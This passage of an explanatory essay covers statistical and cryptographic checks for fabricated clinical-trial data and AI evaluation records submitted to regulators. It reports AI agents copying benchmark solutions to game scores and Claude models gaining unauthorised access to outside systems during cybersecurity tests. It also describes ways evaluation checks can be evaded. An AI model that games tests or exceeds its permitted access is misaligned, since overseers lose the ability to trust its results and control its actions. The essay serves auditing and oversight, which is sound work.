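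In a *Letter to the editor*, Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2024) replied that fraud is only one reason a publication can be unreliable. In their later reanalysis, *Accuracy and distribution*, they call it unwise to infer the presence or absence of fraud from published data. Outsiders can establish that a number is impossible or improbable, but finding out why requires an investigation. They add that the reason matters little to readers, who mainly need to know whether the trial is reliable.

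They also found problems the original test could not detect. One trial listed nine smokers and 38 non-smokers among 43 participants. For a third of the reported p-values, none of the standard tests they tried gave a matching result. Some of these discrepancies may be copying errors by Levayer and colleagues, because the reanalysis used their data set without checking it against the papers. More fundamentally, the test detects only groups that are too different or too alike. Ten p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would be very unlikely in a genuine trial, but they combine to about 0.5 and pass.

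Bolland and colleagues have the stronger case on whether the results are reassuring. Suppose the test gave extreme results for 43 percent of fabricated trials, the rate for retracted trials at Carlisle's looser threshold, and for 10 percent of honest ones, the rate expected by chance. If 5 percent of the 167 trials were fabricated, about 19 would have extreme results, compared with 17 if none were. Levayer and colleagues found 20. Their data therefore can't distinguish a field without fabrication from one with fabrication in one trial in 20, although they count against fraud on a much larger scale. Treating the trial from the suspected group as explained also doesn't show that fraud is absent.

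An anomaly is evidence of fabrication, so the advice to infer nothing about fraud goes too far if it means otherwise. Under the same assumptions, a flag would raise the probability of fabrication from 2 percent to about 8 percent, and a pass would lower it to about 1.3 percent. A large enough anomaly, or several independent ones, could raise the probability much further. But ruling out every innocent explanation usually requires records that outsiders don't have, so a published accusation needs more than the anomaly. An editor deciding only whether to rely on a trial can act on less evidence.

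### Fabricators who correct their mistakes

Screening works best against people who fabricate carelessly. Mo and colleagues note that if someone invents plausible patients and calculates the statistics correctly, tests such as GRIM will not detect the fabrication. They expect fabricators to adapt as checks become routine, just as a customs trader who knows Benford's law can choose first digits that fit it.

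In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three imaginary trials of eye treatments in November 2024, to test how well a language model could fabricate data. Of 304 forensic checks, 103 (33.9 percent) found signs of fabrication, including names that didn't match patients' gender, baseline visits on weekends, and almost no correlation between variables that should have been related. In 12 refined data sets, only 14 of 304 checks (4.6 percent) found a problem, and four of the sets passed as authentic.

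Genuine data would also fail some of these checks. If all the checks were independent tests with a 5 percent threshold, genuine data would fail about 15 of the 304, and only about three of 12 genuine data sets would pass all their checks. Not all the checks were of this kind, since a mismatch between name and gender isn't a matter of chance. Still, the refined data failed only 4.6 percent of the checks, so counting failures would do little to distinguish them from real data.

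Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so these results probably understate what a fabricator could now do. Greenbaum (*Scientific slop*, 2026) argues that generative AI makes deliberate research fraud easier to commit and harder to detect, which could raise the base rate of fraud and lower the sensitivity of existing checks.

Lower sensitivity also makes the remaining flags less reliable. If careful fabrication cut the sensitivity in the example of 1,000 submissions from 80 to 20 percent, the check would catch four fabrications and still raise 49 false alarms, so only one flag in 13 would be right. The regulator could misread the fall in confirmed cases as a fall in fraud. To tell whether fraud had fallen, it would have to investigate some submissions that passed. A random audit of 100 of them would have about an 83 percent chance of including at least one of the 16 missed fabrications,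 though the auditors would still need evidence from outside the data set to recognise a fabrication.

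## Statistical checks on submitted AI evaluation records

Developers of the most capable AI models must now report some test results to regulators or the public. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, document the results and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a company intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

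California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

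Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, point out that the AI Act requires documented evidence but no particular benchmark. What an inspector can check therefore depends on what the developer puts in the record:

| Contents of the record | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| One score | Whether that score is possible with that number of questions |
| Several measures from one test | Whether they can all be true together |
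| The result for every question in every run | Whether the totals are right and the runs differ as much as they should |
| Token counts, times and hardware | Whether the hardware could have done the work in time |
| Transcripts | Whether the answers deserve the grades they received |

Published results usually come with little detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually nothing to compare it with.

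Five transcripts per evaluation won't reveal much, though regulators can demand more. If a developer had altered 5 percent of its transcripts, a random sample of five would include an altered one only 23 percent of the time. The developer also draws the sample itself.

### Scores that a single run can't produce

The science benchmark GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. A model that answers 173 correctly scores 87.4 percent, and one that answers 174 correctly scores 87.9 percent, so a single run can't score 87.6 percent. The GRIM test uses the same arithmetic to detect impossible means. Only 199 of the 1,001 one-decimal scores from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a person who made up a score would fail the check about four times in five.

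An average of several runs can take more values than the score of a single run. Two runs with 173 and 174 correct answers average 87.6 percent, as do four runs with 694 correct answers out of 792 in total. With six or more runs, every score with one decimal place is possible, so the check can't flag anything. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. A flag may therefore mean only that the developer averaged several runs without mentioning it.

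Rounding can also cause false alarms. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports all 256 scores from running four open models 64 times each on GPQA Diamond. Eighteen of these scores match no possible number of correct answers. One is 34.9 percent, but 69 correct answers give 34.8 percent and 70 give 35.4. The likely cause is software that rounded twice, in this case from 34.848 to 34.85 and then to 34.9, which would explain all 18 scores. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes free software for such checks that can allow for an error of one unit in the last decimal place. With that allowance, all 18 scores pass, but 87.6 still fails.

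A score can also be impossible because the developer left out some of the questions. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, in which a limit on answer length cut off many responses. The model got 82 questions right, and 103 responses contained no readable answer. The researchers counted the unreadable responses as wrong, which gave a score of 41.4 percent. Leaving them out would have given 86.3 percent. The strict check would flag 86.3 percent, because the closest possible score on 198 questions is 86.4 percent (171 correct answers), but the allowance for rounding would accept it.

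The researchers then raised the limit, asked only those 103 questions again and disclosed that they had done so. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), a study of grading rules, recommends that evaluators state the rule they used, report how often it applied and publish more than one score. Strict format rules can push a model's score below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI measured 15 percent for Yi-34B-Chat for this reason, so a score below chance isn't a sign of fabrication either.

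### Scores that contradict one another

Tests of systems that sort items into two classes usually produce several measures, which constrain one another. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The developer reports that the filter caught 81 percent of the harmful requests, classified 84.73 percent of all requests correctly, and had an F1 score of 0.4894. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that were harmful.

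Each figure is possible on its own. But the first means that the filter caught 81 harmful requests, and the second means that it got 932 requests right in total, so it must have passed 851 harmless requests and blocked 149. F1 would then be

2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 149 + 19) = 0.4909

At least one of the three figures must be wrong, or the test set was not the one the developer described.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this reasoning into a general method. Their software checks whether any whole numbers of correct answers would give all the reported scores. If none would, the scores don't fit the stated experiment. They used it, or an earlier version, in three areas of medical research.

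The first was software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the black border around it makes up about 30 percent of the pixels. Some researchers counted the border, which any program can recognise as free of vessels, and this raised their accuracy. Others left it out, and researchers rarely reported which they had done. Among 100 papers, about 30 percent of the scores fitted neither way of counting. The others fitted only one, so Fazekas and Kovács could tell which pixels the researchers had used. They found that researchers had been ranking algorithms by scores that were not comparable.

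The second area was predicting premature birth from electrical signals in the womb. Another team had reimplemented the methods of 11 papers that had reported near-perfect results, and concluded that the researchers had probably added artificial copies of the rare premature births before splitting the data. Near-copies of the same patient could then appear in both the training data and the test data. Fazekas and Kovács checked one of these papers using only its published scores. No division of the 38 real premature births and 262 other records could produce those scores, but a data set with 244 premature births, most of them artificial, could.

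They also examined the ten most cited papers in a survey of skin-lesion classification, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two passed, and three had a few inconsistencies that may have been typing errors. One of the other two reported an accuracy higher than both the share of positive cases classified correctly and the share of negative ones, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The last paper used an unusual definition that explained its figures.

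Fazekas and Kovács describe the inconsistencies as certain because the test involves no probability. As with GRIM, only the mismatch between the scores and the assumed experiment is certain. None of these cases established that anyone had invented a result. The birth study is the most useful precedent for an AI regulator because it exposed an undisclosed change to the test set without access to the model.

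### How much should repeated runs differ?

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two genuine runs of the same test give slightly different scores. Someone who invents the second score may put it too close to the first, as the standard deviations in the hot-sauce experiment were too alike. To test for this, an inspector needs to know how much scores from genuine runs should differ.

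Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. The result on that question has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for a question that the model always or never gets right. If the answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score over N questions is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

The simple binomial formula uses only the average success rate p:

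√(p(1 − p) / N)

This treats every question as equally hard. When difficulty varies, it gives too large an answer, because

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = N × p(1 − p) − Σ (pᵢ − p)²

For example, suppose a model always answers 140 of the 198 questions correctly, never answers 20 of them correctly, and has an even chance on each of the other 38. Its average score is 80.3 percent. Only its results on those 38 questions can vary between runs, so the standard deviation is √(38 × 0.25)/198, or 1.6 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives 2.8.

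The binomial formula can also overstate how much real models' scores vary between runs. The 64 scores that Zhu and colleagues reported for their largest model have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the formula predicts 3.3. If the formula were right, 64 runs would agree this closely only about once in 10,000 times, so an inspector who trusted it would wrongly flag the scores as too similar. Few developers report 64 runs of one test, but five runs on each of 16 benchmarks would provide about as much evidence and could lead to the same mistake.

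In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems to measure the error in their scores. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7 percent of the problems, so few problems could change its score between runs. The binomial margin of error was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for reruns on the same problems.

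The interval was also about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems, because it treated five attempts at one problem as five separate problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from a different choice of questions. Only prediction noise matters when an inspector compares reruns on a fixed set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the margins of error when questions come in related groups.

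An inspector can estimate it from a record that lists the result for every question in at least two runs. If the model got a question right in a share q of R runs, the estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is

q(1 − q) × R / (R − 1)

For a question with four correct answers in five runs, the estimate is 0.16 × 5/4, or 0.20. The inspector can add up the estimates for all the questions to get the expected spread of the totals, then compare it with the actual spread.

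This comparison could expose a developer who ran a test 20 times and submitted only the best five runs. If honest runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the selected runs would average about 2.8 points too high, and their scores would vary only about half as much as expected from the individual answers. Five runs that close together would not be unusual enough to flag on one benchmark, but the same pattern on ten benchmarks would be very hard to attribute to chance.

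Runs can also be identical for innocent reasons. Developers can set a model to choose its most likely word every time, which removes most of the variation, and a server may return a stored answer to a repeated question. Different settings, by contrast, can make genuine scores differ widely. Zhu and colleagues listed the correct answer first in their standard set-up, and changing its position moved their largest model's score by 6.1 points, almost three times the standard deviation between runs. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 percent. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings, but couldn't identify which ones because developers often don't report them.

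### Tokens, seconds and hardware

Inspectors can also apply the throughput check that would have helped with laboratory analysts who reported too many tests. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a record lists 2 billion output tokens in six hours, the hardware must have produced about 93,000 tokens a second:

2,000,000,000 / (6 × 3,600) ≈ 92,600

Suppose the developer declares 64 chips, each producing at most 1,000 tokens a second with this model. Together they would have needed about 8.7 hours, so the record is wrong about the tokens, the time or the hardware.

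An outsider would find it hard to establish the maximum speed, which depends on the size of the model, the length of the texts and how many requests each chip handles at once. A large developer also has so many chips that it would seldom reach the limit. Checking one long transcript may be more informative, because a model generates a single answer mostly in sequence and extra chips help much less. If a transcript has 400,000 output tokens and its time stamps span ten minutes, the model must have averaged about 667 tokens a second. An inspector could compare that with the speed customers get, though the developer may have faster equipment for its own use.

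Counting requests is a simpler check. Zhou and colleagues planned 16,000 requests (16 models, two prompts, 100 problems and five runs). Five requests, all for one problem, returned nothing, so the team dropped that problem for every model and prompt. This left 15,840 results, and the paper explains why. If a record lacks such an explanation, an inspector should ask about the missing 160, just as a drug inspector asks about injections missing from a laboratory's report.

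### Why digit tests don't suit benchmark scores

Benchmark scores usually cover too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply. If a group of models all score between 80 and 99 percent, every score begins with 8 or 9, and the first digits reflect only how hard the test is for those models.

The possible last digits of a score depend on the number of questions in the benchmark. On a single run of GPQA Diamond, every possible score between 85 and 95 percent ends in 4 or 9 when rounded to one decimal place. A test for uniform last digits would flag a list of honest scores in that range, even though evenly distributed last digits would be the suspicious pattern.

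Digit tests work best when people write down or invent numbers by hand. But software records most AI test results, and the result for each question is often a 1 or a 0. Digit tests might still help with evaluations that rely on people's notes, such as a study that times volunteers on a laboratory task with and without help from a model. Token counts and running times vary more widely than scores and might roughly follow Benford's law, but a fabricator could get realistic values by running any model.

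### Genuine outputs from another model

Suppose a developer runs its safety tests on an older model that refuses almost all dangerous requests, then submits the complete record under the name of a newer model that refuses fewer. The scores will be possible and consistent with one another, repeated runs will differ by the right amount, and the token counts will match the transcripts. If the developer also declares the hardware it really used, the record will pass the throughput check.

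All these checks compare the numbers with one another or with what a real test would produce, and results from a swapped model do come from a real test. Bioequivalence laboratories left similar records when they measured one volunteer's blood under another's number, but reusing the same blood produced matching curves. A developer who swaps models does not need to use any output twice. Exposing the swap takes evidence from outside the numbers, such as a rerun or a log that identifies the model. A swap can also happen by accident, as with the questions that Claude Fable 5 passed to Claude Opus 4.8.

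### Wrong results from working software

An honest developer can submit a misleading result if its testing software has a hidden fault. Li and colleagues documented such faults in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 200 items from each benchmark. They edited the items to see whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the format or wording did. Their software had five kinds of fault:

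| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Edits that had no effect | One type of formatting edit never reached the text that the scoring program used for two benchmarks |
| Unreadable answers | The software could read only 44 percent of Qwen's answers on one benchmark and counted the rest as wrong |
| Wrong scoring | The software treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer |
| Wrong margins of error | The calculation ignored the link between each original item and its edited version |
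| Ambiguous measure | Qwen's score didn't change when the edits swapped demographic groups, which could mean that the model was fair or that the test wasn't working |

The scoring fault gave Mistral 0.99 on a test of social bias. This score meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype, but a reader would take it for excellent fairness. No numerical check would flag it, since 198 out of 200 is a possible score. A developer that submitted it would not have fabricated anything, but the EU's fines also cover negligence, so it would matter how carefully the developer had checked its software.

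Li and colleagues introduced another fault, which did show in the scores, when they repaired the software and changed how it scored a benchmark on toxic language. The new version looked for two particular tokens among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the software defaulted to the more common answer. Changes in format and wording then had exactly zero effect on the score, which an inspector might have taken as a sign of invented data. The researchers found the cause only by looking at the probabilities behind the scores.

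Li and colleagues propose six checks that results should pass before anyone treats them as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could qualify, because two of the checks were not yet in place. Their work is a single case study, so it doesn't show how common the faults it describes are. They recommend that anyone who submits benchmark evidence to a regulator also publish a history of the faults they found, including each wrong number, how they discovered it and how much correcting it changed the result. This history would help an inspector distinguish a repaired fault from a suspicious change, although a dishonest developer could leave entries out.

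## Logs, independent copies and reruns as checks on AI evaluation records

A developer that swaps models or uses faulty test software can submit figures that pass every numerical check, so an inspector also needs evidence other than the figures. Drug inspectors had the instruments' audit trails, WADA had a whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database, and the FDA had stored blood plasma to measure again. For AI tests, the closest equivalents are a complete list of test runs, logs held by someone other than the developer, and a rerun of the same model.

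### A list of every run

AI developers can test into compliance more cheaply than drug laboratories can. If a developer ran a test ten times and reported only the most favourable result, a run register would show the other nine runs. The register is an append-only list, so the developer can add entries but can't change or remove them. Each entry would give the run's number, model, test version, settings, start time and result. The list has to include abandoned runs, because a developer can stop a run that is going badly, as analysts at the Fresenius plant did.

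Large developers run so many tests that they can lose track of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

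A register with a column for internet access would have helped only if its entries were correct. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, so an entry copied in good faith from the test plan would have been wrong.

### How a hash commitment works

A regulator needn't take the developer's word that nobody has edited the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A developer can use this to commit to an entry without revealing it:

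1. The developer writes the entry, such as "Run 41, model M, GPQA Diamond, 87.4%", and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash and sends only the hash to the regulator, who notes the time.
3. Months later, the regulator asks for the entry, and the developer hands it over with the random number.
4. The regulator calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the entry since step 2.

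The random number keeps anyone who sees the hash from working out the score. Scores from 0 to 100 with one decimal place have only 1,001 possible values, so without the random number, someone could hash each value and look for a match.

Separate commitments would still let the developer keep quiet about an inconvenient run. Each entry should therefore include the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

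Altering or deleting entry 41 then changes every hash from the 41st onwards, so a regulator who holds only the latest hash can detect the change. If an outsider had held such a hash for the Moscow laboratory's messages, investigators could have used it to detect the rewriting. They would still have needed the other copy or the deleted data to recover the original wording.

A commitment doesn't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it. The developer can invent a score, name the wrong model or never enter the run. Requiring an entry before each run starts would make leaving out a run riskier, because the developer would have to decide to hide it before knowing the result.

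*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a testing platform with a working prototype. Someone who contributes a test submits the questions and the scoring program, and the platform records a commitment to both. The contributor then puts the questions to every registered model, stores the answers and calculates the scores. At least three reviewers see small portions of the test, compare them with the commitment and rerun the scoring. A public source of randomness selects the portions, so the contributor can't predict which ones reviewers will check. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers and logs.

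These commitments prevent contributors from changing the questions or the scoring once they know which model is winning, but they don't cover what developers do. PeerBench tests each model once on each live test, but a developer could presumably register several versions of a model and advertise the best. The models also answer over a connection that the developer controls, so the platform can't verify which model is answering. A regulator would need the same commitments from the developer, covering its runs as well as its tests.

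### Who else could hold the logs

An inspector could look for unlisted runs in records that the developer doesn't control.

| Holder of the logs | What the logs would show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which machines ran, when and for how long | Usually, which test ran and what the model answered |
| Benchmark owner who runs the test | Questions, answers and scores | Which model answered, and the developer's own practice runs |
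| Outside evaluator inside the company | Settings, transcripts and results | Records that the company doesn't show the evaluator |

A cloud provider's records could show 60 blocks of machine time where the register lists only 40 runs. The other 20 might be training or customer traffic, so the mismatch would only be a reason to ask what they were. Google and Meta run their models largely in their own data centres, so there is no outside provider to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, but some of the companies they rent from are also their investors.

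Outsiders usually need the developer's consent to test a model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Running the test again

Repeating an AI test can be much cheaper than remeasuring blood samples. At $20 per million output tokens, 198 answers of 5,000 tokens each cost about $20. Repeated tests also don't use up a model, as they eventually would a tube of plasma. Long agent tasks cost far more, but an inspector can repeat a random selection of them.

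A rerun needs the same weights (the numbers that define a trained model), settings, harness and version of the tasks. Since developers update and retire models, a regulator could require them to keep a copy of the weights used in each test. The developer could store the copy itself if it had registered a hash of the file at the time of the test, so that others could check that the file hadn't changed.

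Even with everything the same, the model will usually word its answers differently the second time, so the inspector has to compare distributions of answers. Call the submitted answers to a prompt A and the new ones B. One test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Here S is the average similarity between two different answers, for example the share of characters that match. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the analyst shuffles all the answers into two new sets and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original.

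Many prompts with a few answers each can be enough to tell two models apart. Suppose one model names the number 7 in 60 percent of its answers to a prompt and another does so in 40 percent. With ten answers from each, the expected difference is only 0.9 standard errors. Over 25 such prompts, the squared z-scores would add up to about 46 on average. For two sets of answers from the same model, the sum would average 25 and would reach 46 less than 1 percent of the time.

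In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied a test of this type to commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the alterations they tried at a median rate of 77 percent. Eleven of 31 services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. A provider may compress a model to save memory, so a difference isn't proof of deception.

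A regulator that had the frozen weights could run the test on the submitted transcripts. It could then catch a developer that submitted an older model's results under a newer model's name, without having to guess which older model was used. However, a changed system prompt could also cause the test to flag the transcripts. Single-letter answers also contain little information about which model wrote them.

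### Hardware that signs the result

A regulator might not need a rerun if the computer had recorded which model it ran the first time. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a test starts, the chip hashes the test software, and that software hashes the weights and the questions. The chip then signs a report linking these hashes to the results. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the hash of the weights against the register.

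*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in this way. The developer can keep its weights secret, and the auditor its questions. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that the protection itself slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent, mainly because of data transfer, and had almost no effect on larger models and longer texts.

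But a signature proves only what happened in the signed run. A developer could do trial runs on ordinary machines, then sign the run whose result it prefers. If it owns the hardware, it also has the physical access needed to try to extract the key. The chip would also have signed the score of 0.99 that Li and colleagues' software gave Mistral for preferring stereotypes, because the software did produce that number.

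### How well can software read transcripts?

Finding that sort of error, or a model that looked up the answers, requires reading the transcripts, but there are usually too many for people to read. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool called HackDetect. It uses the benchmark's description to work out what the model was supposed to do and which information it wasn't supposed to have. It then picks out suspicious events, such as opening a hidden file, and passes them one at a time to a language model to judge.

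The judge must show that a shortcut was available, that the model used it and that the scoring program gave credit for the result. A model that opened an answer file but ignored it therefore passes. The tool also checks that every line the judge cites exists in the records.

To measure its errors, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of research problems, by hand:

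| Hand label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the solution from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out the solution | 2 | 10 |
| Remembered the solution without using tools | 0 | 3 |

Of the tool's 31 flags, 29 were right, a positive predictive value of 94 percent. That value depends on how common copying is, and here 38 of the 53 solutions were copies. The tool flagged 29 of those 38 copies, and it also flagged two of the 12 solutions that a model had worked out itself. If those rates held for a benchmark where only 5 percent of solutions were copied, about 19 percent of flags would be right. Twelve cases are too few to give a reliable false-positive rate. On a second set of 21 transcripts, from another benchmark, the tool agreed with every human label.

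HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 successful Frontier Science transcripts. The shortcut raised scores, which averaged 0.85 when the answer closely matched the source paper and 0.40 otherwise. In another benchmark, an empty submission received full marks solely because the scoring was faulty.

When a detection tool finds little or nothing, the result is reassuring only if the tool can reliably detect real cases. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested a scorer that searches models' answers for distinctive lines from the official bug fix, as a sign that the model had memorised it. The scorer flagged only 3 of 168 answers. Two people read a selection of the answers and agreed that five reproduced the fix. The scorer had caught one of these five, and its other two flags were false alarms. Its estimated sensitivity, adjusted for how the answers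 were selected, was 0 percent for one model and 19 percent for the other, but both figures are very uncertain because they rest on only five cases. Yang and colleagues concluded that the scorer had failed as a measuring instrument and declined to infer that copying was rare.

Researchers checked nine set-ups on a public leaderboard for three routes by which answers could leak: training data, searches during the test, and the test software. They ruled out a leak only if they had complete evidence against it, so missing records could not clear a set-up. None of the 27 combinations of set-up and leak route met that standard, although the researchers confirmed leaks in only four set-ups. If an AI regulator adopted a similar rule, a developer would gain nothing by failing to keep logs.

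In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, recommends starting with a reviewing model that flags too much and refining its instructions after people have checked the flags. Combining several reviewing models reduced the effect of one model's occasional errors, and giving the models the intended solutions made them more reliable. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or a representative subset if they need to keep the remaining questions secret. Those who can't share any should at least disclose their settings and how they searched for cheating.

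Under the EU's code of practice, the developer chooses which subset of transcripts to hand over. The subset would be much better evidence if the developer didn't choose it. If the developer first had to commit to a hash of every transcript, the AI Office could draw the sample, and the developer couldn't edit the chosen transcripts without detection before handing them over.

### What METR saw and the public did not

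Outsiders need access to transcripts and run lists to make much use of them. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access makes. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every few months, and it prepared a fuller internal version of the August 2026 report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. They tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

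METR's next assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

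METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the ratio fell to 1.4. The reviewers therefore had to use judgement even though they had the data.

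METR's reviewers also had both versions of the August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number but left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic had been. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

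Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redaction on this scale is avoidable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

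Anthropic justifies secrecy by saying that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the alternative to publishing everything is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. It also says the redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down, so its reasons are not only commercial, although the secrecy also protects its lead.

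In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for publishing the evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. By contrast, a financial auditor can confirm a bank balance without publishing the statement, because another auditor would get the same figure. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports Cotra's case because other experts might interpret it differently.

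Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment in November 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by 11 December as a compromise. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the committee from seeing it. Confidential disclosure would largely meet the objection about helping competitors, as long as nobody leaked the report.

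Anthropic could also give the committee a hash of the unredacted assessment now and publish the text once it has lost its commercial value, much as PeerBench publishes retired tests. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the assessment in the meantime. But that wouldn't help legislators who have to decide before then.
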